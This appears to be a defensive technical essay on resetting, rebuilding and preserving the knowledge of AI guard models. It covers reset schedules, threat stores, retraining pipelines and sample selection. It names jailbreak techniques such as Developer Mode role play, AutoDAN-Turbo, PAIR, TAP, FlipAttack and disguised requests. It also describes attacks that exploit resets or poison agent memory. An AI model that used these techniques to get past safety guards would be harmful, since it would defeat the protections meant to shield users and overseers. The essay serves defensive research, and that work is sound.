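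Drift can also happen all at once, such as when someone tampers with the defender or a bad record enters its store. Suppose this happens λ times a day on average, and each event lets through J extra attacks a day until the next reset. An event is equally likely at any point in the interval, so its effect lasts T/2 days on average. These events therefore let through an average of λJT/2 extra attacks a day. The formula for gradual drift has the same form, so the team can add λJ to d. One event every 200 days that lets through 10 attacks a day would raise d from 0.1 to 0.15 and shorten the best interval from 20 days to about 16.

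An average is a poor guide to rare disasters, though. If resets are 20 days apart, tampering just after one could let through 200 attacks before the next reset. A team that could tolerate only 50 would need to detect the tampering sooner or reset every five days, whatever the formula recommends.

### Attackers who learn the schedule

van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, studied the timing of resets as a game. An attacker and a defender compete for a resource such as a server. Either can take control at any moment by paying a cost, but players don't find out that the other has moved until they move themselves. Each player's score is the share of time they are in control, minus their average spending on moves.

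Regular resets do well if the attacker gets no information during the game. For a given average rate, evenly spaced resets with a random starting time beat any schedule that draws each gap independently at random. But regular resets fail badly if the attacker can find out when the last one happened. The attacker then knows when the next one is due, moves straight after it and controls the resource virtually all the time, as Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues explain in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*.

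The defender can respond by drawing the wait before each reset from an exponential distribution. A reset is then equally likely in the next hour no matter how long ago the last one was, so knowing when that was gives the attacker no advantage. In experiments, van Dijk and colleagues got better results by adding a fixed delay before each random wait.

The relative cost of moves affected the defender's score much more than the exact form of randomness did. Bowers and colleagues report that when both sides' moves cost the same, the defender scored about 0.13 with exponential waits and 0.15 with the added delay. When the attacker's moves cost four times as much as the defender's, the scores were 0.75 and 0.85. If resets cost little enough, the defender can make them so often that a rational attacker gives up, because no takeover lasts long enough to justify the cost of the move.

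Randomness has a cost in the interval model, because long gaps allow more extra drift than short gaps save. If the intervals have mean μ and variance σ², the daily cost becomes

C = L/μ + d(μ² + σ²)/(2μ)

The table uses L = 20 and d = 0.1 again, with resets every 20 days on average.

| Time between resets | Daily cost | What an attacker who saw the last reset can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 20 days | 2.00 | The date of the next reset |
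| Any length from 10 to 30 days, equally likely | 2.08 | No reset for 10 days, then one within the next 20 |
| 10 days plus an exponential wait averaging 10 | 2.25 | No reset for 10 days, then the same chance every day |
| An exponential wait averaging 20 days | 3.00 | The same chance every day |

Resetting at random intervals of 10 to 30 days costs only 4% more than a fixed schedule and already hides the date of the next reset. Exponentially distributed intervals cost 50% more, which is hard to justify unless attackers can tamper with the defender again quickly after every reset.

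In the game FlipIt, a reset can only help the defender, but a reset that erases an AI defender's threat knowledge also leaves it weaker for a time. An attacker who reruns an old script every hour will find that period even if they couldn't predict it. Bowers and colleagues advise defenders to hide the times of their resets, but a chatbot's guard can hardly do this because its answers reveal the reset.

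Shortening the weak period, or getting through it before the restored copy goes into service, is more useful. Platania and colleagues prepare a clean virtual machine in advance and then swap it in, which takes about eight seconds. A team could likewise retrain and test a restored guard while the old one is still working. If the team suspects that an attacker controls the old guard, it can't safely wait and may have to put another checker in front of the restored guard while that guard relearns.

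### Resetting many defenders

If a company runs 100 AI defenders and resets them all on the same night, they all lose their learned threat knowledge at once. Staggering the resets avoids this. Suppose relearning takes two days and the company resets ten defenders every two days. At any moment, ten are relearning and the other 90 still have their threat knowledge. The company can also see how the first ten behave before it restores the same baseline on the rest.

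Sousa, Bessani and colleagues, in *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery*, worked out the limits of staggering for a replicated firewall. If there are n copies, at most k can recover at once and each recovery takes up to D days, a full round takes at least

⌈n/k⌉ × D

where the brackets mean rounding up. For the 100 guards this is 10 × 2, or 20 days, which happens to match the best interval without saved knowledge. If the company allowed only five weak guards at a time, a round would take 40 days and the daily cost per guard would rise from 2 to 2.5. Faster relearning would make shorter rounds possible.

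Sousa and colleagues also calculate that their firewall needs at least 2f + k + 1 copies to cope with f compromised copies while k others recover. Four copies are therefore enough when one is compromised and another is recovering, because the healthy copies can outvote the compromised one. A hundred guards that each protect a different chatbot don't vote, and an attacker who can choose between chatbots will look for one whose guard has just been reset. Staggering the resets would protect them better if a neighbouring guard that still had its threat knowledge also checked the traffic of each newly reset one.

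Infrequent resets can be enough when the copies differ. Platania and colleagues modelled seven replicas that each held a terabyte of data. Checking and transferring that much data takes over eight hours, so at most two replicas can be reset a day. With one reset a day, each replica was reset once a week, and the system still had a 95% chance of surviving 30 years if each replica had a 54% chance of getting through a year uncompromised. This result assumes that the replicas fail independently, which would not be true of identical guards.

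### Resets triggered by events

A team can also reset a defender when something looks wrong, which deals with sudden drift much faster than a schedule does. In the example of tampering that lets through 10 attacks a day, a reset after one day limits the total to 10, compared with up to 200 on a 20-day schedule.

Sousa and colleagues combine triggered and scheduled resets. Each replica of their firewall can report either a suspicion about another replica or a definite detection of a fault in it. The reports have no effect until they come from f + 1 replicas, which guarantees that at least one of the reporting replicas is not faulty. If all of those reports are definite detections, the reported replica resets at once. If some are only suspicions, it waits for a reserved slot, so that false suspicions can't take too many healthy replicas out of service together. Scheduled resets continue in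 the background to clear undetected faults. The reserved slots lengthen a full round of scheduled resets, doubling it when f and k are both 1.

False alarms do more harm when a reset erases a lot. With L = 20, one unnecessary reset every ten days adds an average of 2 attacks a day, as many as the total under the best fixed schedule. With L = 5 it adds 0.5, so keeping threat knowledge also lets a team use a more sensitive trigger. Alarms can also come too late. Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a power-grid relay that works in cycles of four milliseconds, while one check for faked signals needs 15 to 20 seconds of data. They argue that safety-critical systems should not rely on detection alone to make decisions.

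Attackers may also trigger a reset on purpose. If the attacker in the bank's case knew that the team would restore the 1 March baseline after a surge of wrongly blocked customers, they could try to cause that surge, perhaps by filing false complaints that taught the guard to block mortgage questions. The reset would then reopen the hole they wanted. An automatic full reset should therefore depend on evidence that outsiders can't easily produce, such as a weight file that doesn't match the last version the team signed. Customer complaints are a good reason to investigate, or to do a partial reset that keeps the transcripts of the attacker's earlier attempts.

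## Keeping threat knowledge in a store outside the model

The bank's forty transcripts can protect a restored guard only if it receives the right ones when a similar attack arrives. In a design with a threat store, software around the frozen model looks up the relevant records or rules and adds them to the model's input text.

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, built such a system for AI agents and tested it against attack tools that adapt to the defence. The system puts the stored rules into the agent's own prompt, so the agent defends itself without a separate guard model.

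### From a successful attack to a rule

The system goes through the same steps for every request:

1. It looks up the most relevant rules in its library and adds them to the agent's system prompt.
2. The agent carries out the request or refuses it.
3. A judge, which is a separate call to the same language model, examines the request, the agent's actions and the results from its tools. It decides whether the agent did something harmful.
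4. If so, the system saves a record of the episode with the judge's diagnosis. It saves nothing from harmless or refused requests.
5. The model turns the record into at most three general rules.
6. The system compares each new rule with the existing ones and files it in the library.

A rule can only help with later requests, so by the time it exists, the attack behind it has already worked once.

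Each rule has a name, a description, a scope, a list of conditions that signal an attack, a list of responses and a note on how the original failure caused harm. One rule came from an attack in which a user told the model to play an unrestricted "Developer Mode" and argue that fraud had decided the 2020 US election. It covers any request to adopt a fictional mode without restrictions and then produce something the model would normally refuse. One of its warning signs is an explicit instruction to ignore safety guidelines. The response is to refuse the role play but still help with any harmless task inside it. The system retrieved this rule 303 times and counted 95% of those uses as successes.

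The bank could turn its forty transcripts into a similar rule. The rule would cover requests for customer details in the form of a table, a file or code. The warning sign would be blank fields about a customer other than the one logged in, and the response would be to block the request unless the data is plainly invented.

To keep near-duplicates from piling up in the library, the system compares the name of each new rule with the five most similar existing names. If none is close, the system adds the rule on its own. Otherwise, the model can merge it into an existing rule, place it above a narrower one, or group it with related rules under a more general parent. The rules form a tree in which parents are working rules too, so a general rule about fictional modes may catch a version that none of the specific rules describes.

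### How retrieval works

To find relevant rules, the system uses an encoder, a separate model that converts a piece of text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If φ(x) is the list for request x and φ(p) the list for rule p, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

s(x, p) = φ(x) · φ(p) / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖φ(p)‖)

A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common. The system takes the three highest-scoring rules, with no more than two from the same branch of the tree, and adds their parents. By default, it also excludes anything scoring below 0.70.

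Suppose the bank's attacker sends the usual half-finished table and it scores 0.84 against the new rule. The guard receives the rule and will probably block the request. The attacker then asks for a short story in which a clerk reads out a customer's account details, and this request scores 0.62. The guard receives no rule and has to rely on the baseline model alone.

A retrieved rule does not guarantee a refusal, because the model still has to decide whether the rule applies. The model is also instructed, above the rules, not to refuse solely because of role play, urgency or coded language. Le and colleagues found cases where the agent had a relevant rule in its prompt and did the harmful thing anyway. In one, it declined to write a command for stealing password hashes from a database, then included one as an example of the syntax.

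### How much the library helped

Le and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time to an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model. They attacked the agent with AutoDAN-Turbo, the tool that builds up reusable strategies, and with X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan an attack over a whole conversation. Both used requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful tasks. They also tested the agent on RedCode, a set of fixed tests for risky code. The table shows attack success rates.

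| What the agent could draw on | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming | RedCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 98.0% | 50.0% | 95.6% |
| Records of past successful attacks | 42.3% | 19.7% | 25.6% |
| Rules written from those records | 28.1% | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| The same rules arranged in a tree | 17.8% | 7.8% | 11.3% |

About 70% of the improvement against AutoDAN-Turbo came from the records alone. A team that saved only raw transcripts might therefore keep much of its protection through a reset.

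Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) got much less benefit from raw records in *MEMBRANE*. Their system is a separate guard built on a model with 8 billion parameters. Averaged over seven test settings on HarmBench, it let through 52.8% of harmful requests with no store, 42.4% with a store of past requests and verdicts, and 15.5% with structured entries that described how each attack worked. Their raw records were barer than Le and colleagues' and their model was probably weaker, so the model may have needed these explicit descriptions. It makes sense to save both raw records and structured entries, since a team can write new entries from old records but can't recover the records from the entries.

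Le and colleagues' comparison with GuardAgent suggests that most of the gains on DeepSeek came from the memory, rather than from having a second model call check the agent. GuardAgent used the same base model to check each action against a fixed specification, and AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded 87.8% of the time. This isn't a perfect control, because GuardAgent checks one action at a time while the judge reviews the whole episode.

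A store that doesn't learn from the attacks it faces also did badly. *SafeHarbor* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a tree of safety rules built from a dataset before deployment. When Le and colleagues ran the released version, the AutoDAN-Turbo attack succeeded against it 93.4% of the time.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash was easy to attack, though, which left a lot of room for improvement. On GLM-5.2, another open model, the system cut AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate from 30.3% to 7.1%. On Kimi K3, it cut the rate from 19.4% to 10.4%. With SafeHarbor, the rate on Kimi K3 was 12.2%, without any new learning.

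The library also slowed the attacks that still worked. In one run of 100 HarmBench tasks, AutoDAN-Turbo beat the undefended DeepSeek agent on 98, after a median of 3 rounds of refinement, and the defended agent on 10, after a median of 11.5. The earliest successes against the defended agent came while the library was still empty, and a careless reset would empty it again.

### A library that stops learning

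Le and colleagues ran one test that is close to restoring a saved copy of a store. They let an agent on GLM-5.2 build its library during the first 100 HarmBench tasks of an X-Teaming attack, then blocked all further changes to the library while the attack continued. They compared this agent with an undefended one and one that kept learning. The last column assumes a run of 320 tasks, because that length fits the percentages and matches the number of HarmBench tasks in their AutoDAN-Turbo tests.

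| Library | Cumulative attack success | Successful attacks out of 320 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 75 |
| Frozen after 100 tasks | 13.4% | 43 |
| Learning throughout | 9.4% | 30 |

The frozen library prevented 32 of the 45 attacks that continued learning prevented. But the cumulative rates understate how much protection was lost by freezing. Both libraries learned in the same way for the first 100 tasks, so nearly all of the 13-attack difference should come from the remaining 220. Over those 220 tasks, the gap is about 6 percentage points, compared with 4 over all 320.

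If operators had reset the library to its task 100 copy at the end of the run, the agent's performance would probably have dropped to roughly the level seen with the frozen library. That would be a real loss, but far smaller than the loss from emptying the library.

A reset in practice could easily go worse than this. The frozen library had learned from X-Teaming and then faced more X-Teaming, whereas a copy saved several months ago may face methods invented since. The attacker in the test also moved on to new tasks, while the bank's attacker would start with scripts that had already beaten the saved version. The agent's weights never changed, so the test can't show whether rules written from one version's failures work as well for an older version. It was also a single run with one agent and one attack.

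Choi and colleagues tested something closer to an outdated copy. They built Membrane's store from five attack methods, then tested the guard against a sixth that was new to it. They ran each test once with the store frozen and once with learning switched on, and measured the learning run near its end. The guard always judged a request before learning from it. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got through.

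| New attack method | Chat, frozen | Chat, after learning | Agent, frozen | Agent, after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP: persuasive rewording | 46.6% | 27.0% | 73.9% | 34.5% |
| PAIR: repeated refinement of a prompt | 17.2% | 16.4% | 42.0% | 23.2% |
| TAP: branching search for a wording that works | 15.9% | 8.0% | 27.8% | 14.3% |
| ReNeLLM: request hidden in a task such as completing code | 13.4% | 3.2% | 31.2% | 1.8% |
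| FlipAttack: letters or words in reverse order | 15.0% | 0.7% | 33.0% | 6.5% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 32.8% | 20.7% | 53.4% | 39.9% |

Restoring a copy of the store saved before one of these methods appeared would return the guard from the second figure in each pair to the first. The loss ranges from under 1 point for PAIR in chat to 39 points for persuasion against agents. An operator can't infer the loss from the copy's age alone, because it depends heavily on what attackers have developed since the copy was saved.

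Choi and colleagues generated these attacks in advance against the model that the guard was protecting, so the attacks didn't adapt to the guard. A determined attacker might do better against either version of the store.

### What other systems store

Stores differ in what each entry holds and where it comes from, and this affects how much a team could rebuild after losing one.

| System | What an entry holds | Source of new entries | What a team could rebuild |
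|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Evolving Defense | A rule with scope, warning signs and responses | Attacks that worked on the agent | The rules, if the episode records survive |
| Membrane | When to block a type of attack and when to allow a harmless request like it | Live requests, each paired with a harmless one | The entries, if the original pairs survive |
| SafeHarbor | A prohibition and a matching exemption | A fixed dataset and generated attacks | Nearly everything |
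| GuardrailAgent | A jailbreak prompt, a summary of an attack paper or a harmful response | Public datasets, research papers and its own missed attacks | The public material |

Membrane's entries describe both what to block and what to allow. For example, an entry about persuasive requests for weapons might block a fictional or academic story that asks for working instructions, but allow a request to brainstorm safety procedures. When the guard gets a case wrong, a language model decides whether to create, revise or delete an entry, and ordinary code rejects entries that are badly formed or duplicate existing ones. At lookup, the system collects up to 15 candidates by similarity. A model call then discards those that share only vocabulary with the request.

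Without the pairing, the share of harmless requests that Membrane refused rose from 3.5% to 15.3% in chat tests and from 6.3% to 26.2% in agent tests. The experiments used ready-made harmless partners, but a live service would have to find or write one for each attack. Choi and colleagues leave that problem for later work.

SafeHarbor pairs its rules in a similar way but gets them from 4,956 harmful and 13,793 harmless agent tasks. A language model rewrites the harmful tasks to make them harder to spot, for example by splitting the goal into innocent-looking steps. The rules are stored in a tree. On a small Qwen model, searching them as a flat list instead cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 89.2% to 48.9%, because the search returned too much irrelevant material. A backup that holds only the text of the rules may therefore work much less well, so a team that restores a store should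 restore its structure as well as its contents.

*GuardrailAgent* keeps three collections: about 2,400 jailbreak prompts, summaries of 30 research papers on attacks, and about 900 responses from successful jailbreaks. It compares each incoming prompt with the first two collections and the chatbot's response with the third. When the response check catches an attack that the prompt check missed, *GuardrailAgent* adds the prompt to the store.

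Starting with an empty store and no outside material, the prompt check went from detecting 3.3% of jailbreaks to 80.0% after about 90 attacks, which gives a rough idea of recovery after a complete loss. A busy public chatbot might see that many attacks in an hour, while a bank's guard that sees two a day would need about six weeks. The recovery depended on the response check, which supplied all the lessons, so a reset that disabled both checks could leave the system with nothing to learn from.

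### Guards that read a written policy

Some guard models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, take a written policy along with the text they are checking. The policy can serve as a small threat store that staff edit by hand. *OwlSight* (2026), a study of monitoring models' written reasoning, put its definitions of each violation into gpt-oss-safeguard's system prompt. *CourtGuard* (2026) notes that the same guard gives its reasoning separately from its verdict, which could help staff see whether it applied a new rule.

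Some guards accept a policy but don't follow it. In the tests for *AdaGuard* (2026), a newer guard for policies that users write, Qwen3Guard received the policy as context but kept sorting text into its own fixed categories. Adding a rule about half-finished tables to such a guard's prompt might have very little effect, and teaching it to recognize the attack would probably require retraining. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) combines a built-in list of harms with an optional section where users can adjust the criteria in plain language.

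Reading a policy takes time, and the guard has to find the part that applies. *LPG* (2026) notes that these guards need no retraining when the rules change but may have to work through a long document for every request. In its measurements, guards that wrote out their reasoning ran more than ten times slower, which is too slow for live moderation. *Jev-Guard* (2026) addresses this by arranging policies in an editable tree and choosing a branch before classifying. It chose the right policy in 93.1% of 7,033 test cases and took an average of 240 milliseconds for both steps. It missed the right policy in the remaining 7%, so a correctly written rule can be in the store and still not affect the decision.

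A policy document often mixes lasting decisions about what to forbid with notes on what current attacks look like. If the bank keeps both in one file, restoring the approved version will delete the rule about half-finished tables. Using two files would avoid this. The lasting decisions would go in a file that changes only with formal approval, and the threat knowledge in another that staff update as attacks come in.

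A language model can do some of the editing instead of staff. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model revise an agent's defences after each round of failures. Their system, HARD, uses each failure to revise either a written security policy that the agent reads or a set of rules that can block an action before it runs. In tests where the attacker spread a harmful goal over several innocent-looking requests, 30.9% of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent. Revising only the blocking rules lowered this to 26.5%, and revising only the written policy lowered it to 4.8%. Revising both gave 12.1%, worse than revising the policy alone. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the blocking rules caught the obvious cases, which left less to learn from when revising the policy.

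### Attacks the store has never seen

The main objection to threat stores is that they usually can't help with an attack until somebody has suffered it. This may be acceptable for a chatbot that occasionally writes something offensive, but it is much harder to accept for an agent that can transfer money or delete records.

Teams can partly avoid this by filling the store in advance. Le and colleagues' system can start with rules from attacks that someone ran offline, and GuardrailAgent collects newly published methods from research papers. The paper summaries alone were enough for strong detection of most of the attack families GuardrailAgent faced. A company with many defenders could also share one store among them, so that lessons from an attack on one protect the rest, though a false or malicious entry would spread just as quickly.

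New variants of a known attack are harder to handle, because searching the store may return nothing relevant. Le and colleagues list this as one cause of their remaining failures and say it is common when an attack looks different on the surface. GuardrailAgent had the same trouble with PAIR and TAP, which repeatedly reword a request. It caught 70% to 91% of those attacks, compared with nearly all attacks that reuse a fixed template.

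Storing an attack's method instead of its wording helps the store work against other attacks. Membrane files its entries under eight families, such as persuasion, assumed personas and encoded text. When Choi and colleagues built a store from one attack method and tested it on others, it kept on average 87% of its score in chat and 88% with agents. The score combines the share of harmful requests blocked with the share of harmless ones allowed, so part of the retained score came from allowing harmless requests.

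Rewording an attack can also make it less effective. GuardrailAgent's developers replaced words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts to make them unlike anything in the store. About 16% got past the comparison with stored prompts, but only 1.4% produced a harmful answer, compared with 4.9% for the original wording. The attacker in this test only swapped synonyms, though, and one who invented a new approach would probably do better.

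How well a store works also depends on the model that uses it. Choi and colleagues ran Membrane with three sizes of the same model family. AutoDAN-Turbo attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time with the 32-billion-parameter model, 20.5% with the 8-billion one and 85.0% with the 4-billion one, which was no better than having no guard. If a reset restores an older, weaker model, even a perfectly preserved store may protect it less than before.

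### Rules that block too much

Each new rule can cause the defender to refuse a harmless request. GuardrailAgent wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, including a request for a one-day itinerary in Rome. That request resembled an entry in a public jailbreak collection that was itself a request for a travel plan. Any reset that keeps the store can leave bad entries like this one in place.

Mistakes by the judge have a similar effect. Le and colleagues let their system keep learning while it worked on harmless tasks, some of which involved steps that look criminal out of context, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge labelled these as harmful, and the resulting rules blocked similar legitimate tasks. The agent scored 66.9% on harmless work with no library, 64.7% with a library that had learned only from attacks and was then frozen, and 63.1% with a library that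 kept learning. The frozen library was therefore slightly better for ordinary users in this case.

Exemptions are the usual remedy for refusals of harmless requests. When Liu and colleagues removed them from SafeHarbor, its refusal rate rose from 89.2% to 94.3% for harmful requests and from 9.1% to 25.0% for harmless ones. Exemptions don't remove the problem entirely. As Membrane learned about persuasion attacks on agents, the share of harmless tasks it refused rose from 5.1% to 17.0%.

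Training the same lessons into the model's weights stopped more attacks but also blocked more harmless requests. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Membrane's guard model on the interactions that the store would have learned from, then tested it on unseen attacks in chat. The fine-tuned model let through only about 1% of the attacks, compared with 13% for the learning store, but it refused 17.5–20.4% of harmless requests, compared with 3.6–5.4% for the store.

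A team that tests only with clean tasks can easily miss over-blocking. Ruan and colleagues tried several language models as the editor of HARD's rules and attacked the agent through false entries in its memory. With GPT-5.5 as the editor, the agent still completed 94.9% of ordinary tasks, and attack success fell from 63.9% to 20.3%. But when a legitimate task came with a contaminated memory, the agent finished it only 7.2% of the time, down from 57.8% before any rules existed. An attacker could therefore keep the agent from doing legitimate work by contaminating its memory, even if the attack did no other harm.

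## Retraining from the baseline on saved attacks

A frozen guard with a threat store can only use what the search returns. Choi and colleagues' fine-tuned guard stopped more attacks because it had learned them in its weights, but restoring older weights would erase that learning. A team can avoid the loss by saving the training data and replacing the current model with a clean starting model trained on every saved attack. This removes the drift and tampering in the old weights, and the new model relearns the threats from the data.

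Retraining from a baseline is ordinary practice in machine learning. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) calls it the most common way to take in a substantial amount of new data. Sangfor Technologies, a security company in Shenzhen, now does it for each new threat to its guard model, with most of the work automated.

### How Sangfor rebuilds its guard

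Sangfor's guard is the small production model from *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. The paper's summary formula shows each round of training starting from the version in service, but its detailed account says that every round starts afresh from the base, a general Qwen model. The version in service only helps to choose the training data. A round has six steps:

1. Sangfor's security staff confirm a new threat, describe it and collect at least 30 examples. Many threats reach them through customers or their own testing. Software also looks for conversations unlike anything in the training data and alerts staff when it finds a group of 30 or more.
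2. Language models turn this evidence into about 4,000 new records, half harmful and half harmless. For a jailbreak technique, they work out its rewriting rules and apply them to plain requests from a pool of over 100,000. For a new kind of harmful content, they imitate the examples and write harmless requests on the same topic.
3. A checking agent sends back records that are malformed or mislabelled. It also checks the batch as a whole. A jailbreak technique, for example, has to appear across all ten of Sangfor's categories of harm.
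4. The guard in service judges each record eight times, and the system uses the results to decide which records to keep.
5. A fresh copy of the base model trains on the kept records from this round and all earlier ones.
6. The system tests the new model and decides whether to release it.

The fourth step matters because a guard facing an unfamiliar threat tends to err in one direction. Version 0 caught only 43% of requests for help with gambling, but it wrongly blocked 67% of harmless role-play requests. The system keeps every record that the guard gets wrong even once or is unsure about. It then adds one easy record for every two hard ones on the side that the guard already handles well, and one for every four on the other side. This shrinks each batch to 50–70% of its original size. When Sangfor dropped the easy records, the F1 score fell from 98.61 to 90.06 for gambling and from 98.44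 to 89.37 for role play.

The release gate uses F1 scores on test cases that the new model hasn't trained on.

| Test result | Next step |
|---|---|
| F1 below 90 on the new threat | Generate the data again; after a second failure, staff take over |
| F1 of 95 or more on the new threat, and no earlier threat down by more than 5 points | Release the new version |
| Anything else | Repair the model with reinforcement learning, then test it again |

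The repair stage penalises missed attacks more heavily than false alarms. Two of the paper's six rounds needed it, and it raised the score on the new threat from 92.65 to 96.65 in the first round and from 93.46 to 98.44 in the fifth.

A gate based on F1 can miss several kinds of failure. If a test set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, a model that catches every attack but wrongly blocks 10% of the harmless cases still scores just over 95. The gate also compares each version only with the one before it, so the score on an old threat could fall four points in every round without ever triggering a repair. A steady F1 score can also hide negative flips. A team that copies this design could add a limit on false positives and compare each score with the best from any earlier version.

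A normal round takes about 16 hours. Staff spend two hours confirming the threat and preparing the evidence. Generating the data takes about five hours, checking and selecting it takes three, and training on eight H100 graphics processors takes six. The repair stage adds about eight hours, for a total of 24. Sangfor's staff previously needed 40 to 90 hours per threat. These times don't include the period before anyone notices a threat or the review before a release. Between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language that the data-writing models handle poorly, and staff took over after two failed attempts.

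### What returning to version 0 would lose

The six threats in the paper entered the training data one at a time. The table shows how well the guard handled each one at the start, after the round that added it, and at the end.

| Threat, in the order Sangfor added them | F1 at version 0 | F1 when first added | F1 at version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.68 | 96.65 | 96.24 |
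| False claims about which country a territory belongs to | 21.56 | 98.98 | 99.12 |
| Safety advice that is actually dangerous | 60.96 | 99.21 | 99.22 |
| Help with gambling | 52.42 | 98.61 | 98.20 |
| Role play | 84.13 | 98.44 | 97.87 |
| Requests disguised as equations | 57.95 | 97.00 | 97.00 |

The guard kept what it had learned. The largest fall from any threat's best score was 0.83 points, for gambling.

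The loss from a plain reset is clearest for the false territorial claims. These often appear in trivial questions, such as one about hot pot that assumes Chongqing is a South Korean city. Sangfor's categories of harm follow local content rules, so an operator elsewhere might not treat this as a threat. The test set has 2,034 harmful and 1,795 harmless cases, so an F1 score of 21.56 means that version 0 caught between 12% and 23% of the harmful cases, and 99.12 means that version 6 caught at least 98%. Restoring version 0 and discarding the data would therefore lower the detection rate by at least 75 percentage points.

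That figure probably overstates the loss in live traffic. Sangfor built its test sets largely from cases that the guard in service got wrong, so an early version was bound to score badly on them. The guard also improved on attacks that Sangfor reproduced from published research. The test sets for these attacks contain only harmful cases, so detection rates can be calculated from the F1 scores. From version 0 to version 6, detection rose from 60% to 89% for one classical-Chinese attack, from 70% to 94% for a role-play attack and from 56% to 86% for an attack written in symbolic logic.

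If Sangfor lost version 6 but kept all the training data, it could rebuild the guard in one training run of about six hours, or 14 with the repair stage. If it had only the staff's descriptions and examples, it would need to regenerate the data, and repeating the six rounds one after another would take 112 hours. If it had lost those too, it would have to wait for attackers to use each method again.

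A team can also use saved data to train a different base model. Sangfor repeated all six rounds with three other base models, of 2 to 8 billion parameters, including one from the Llama family. Their scores on the territorial claims rose from between 16 and 21 to over 98. An adapter trained for the Qwen model wouldn't have worked on the Llama model, so a team that expects to change its base model has a further reason to keep the data.

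Sangfor didn't compare restarting from the base with continuing to train the current version on the same data. Its results therefore show that saved data can preserve threat knowledge through a restart, but not that the restart itself improved the guard.

### Which old attacks to keep

Sangfor keeps the selected records from every round. At 15 threats every two months and 2,000 to 2,800 records per threat, a year would add between 180,000 and 252,000 records, about as many as the 200,000 used to train version 0. If training time grew in proportion to the data, it would roughly double. That growth is manageable for a guard model for a while, but malware vendors receive more new samples than that in a day, so they need to choose which old ones to train on.

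Dropping old samples because they look outdated is risky. *MADAR* (Rahman, Coull and colleagues, 2025) describes a "retrograde malware attack", in which a vendor updates its detector using only new samples, the detector forgets older malware, and an attacker brings the old malware back, perhaps slightly altered. A malware family's absence for a month is also weak evidence that it has died out. Of the 913 families in the paper's Windows data for January 2018, only 551 appeared in February, along with 425 that were not in the January data. The most common families also changed from month to month. Emotet was in the monthly top ten 11 times that year, but the next most consistent family was there only eight times.

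To choose training samples, Rahman and colleagues divide the available places among malware families, then fill half of each family's places with typical samples and half with unusual ones. They find the unusual ones with an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and picks out samples that end up alone after only a few splits. The detector learns what most of a family looks like from the typical samples. The unusual ones cover less common forms, which matters because a family's samples often form several separate clusters.

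On Android apps from 2008 to 2016, a detector trained each year on only the new apps averaged 94.4% accuracy across the current and earlier years. Training on all the data, about 680,000 samples by the end, gave 97.3%. With 50,000 samples, the mixed selection reached 96.9%. About 89% of the apps were harmless, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored about 89%, and the differences between detectors are more informative than their raw accuracy. The 50,000 samples recovered 2.5 of the 2.9 points that the detector lost by ignoring old data.

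Random selection also reached 96.9% in that test with 50,000 samples. Careful selection helped more when the task was harder and fewer samples were saved. In a test that sorted Windows malware into up to 100 families, 100 saved samples gave 68.0% accuracy with the mixed selection and 51.9% with random selection. With 20,000 samples, the gap narrowed to 85.8% against 84.6%, and training on everything gave 86.5%. A team with a large archive can therefore start with random selection, but a team with only a few dozen examples of each attack should make sure to keep the unusual ones.

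The best way to divide the places among malware families also depended on the task. Giving large families more places worked better for telling malware from harmless apps, while giving each family the same number worked better for identifying the family. A guard that only has to block or allow a message has a task closer to the first, though nobody has tested this selection method on guard models.

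Each year, MADAR continues training its current detector instead of restarting it. That detector has already been trained on the samples that the selection leaves out. A fresh model would be trained on only the selected 50,000, so it might do worse. MADAR also draws each selection from a pool of all old samples, so it saves training time but no storage.

### Keeping the attackers as well as the attacks

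Researchers evolving competing programs faced a similar problem in the 1990s. In competitive coevolution, two populations develop by playing against each other, and each can lose the ability to beat opponents it no longer meets. The populations may then cycle through the same strategies, as players do in rock-paper-scissors. In 1997, Rosin and Belew proposed a remedy called the hall of fame, which saves the best opponents from earlier generations. Newcomers play against some of these as well as current opponents.

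*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi et al., 2026) tested a modern version in Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. A language model wrote and revised the programs. Individually, programs evolved against a single opponent beat only about 28% of 294 human-written programs, although as a group they beat or drew with 283 of them. The researchers then ran many rounds, evolving a new program in each round against all the earlier winners. Later programs did better against the human-written ones, which they had never trained against.

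*Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026) proposes the same approach for language-model safety, with one population of jailbreakers and one of defenders. Each side's score depends on its results against all its opponents, so that neither adapts too closely to any one of them.

A saved jailbreak prompt never changes, unlike the opponents in a hall of fame, which can still make new moves. A team that has tested its guard with AutoDAN-Turbo could save the tool and the strategies it has built up. After each restart, the team could run the tool against the new version and collect prompts that the archive doesn't contain. It should keep some saved attackers out of training so that the release tests include attacks the new version wasn't trained on.

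Kumar and colleagues note that each new opponent has less influence as the list of opponents grows. Likewise, 2,400 records of this week's attack make up only about 1% of a training archive that already holds 200,000 others. Sangfor's new versions still learned each threat well, but a team with a larger archive may have to repeat recent attacks several times during training.

### Whether a restart helps a model learn

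Restarting could also help because neural networks can become worse at learning after long training. Dohare and colleagues call this loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting because the network has trouble learning new material, whether or not it retains the old.

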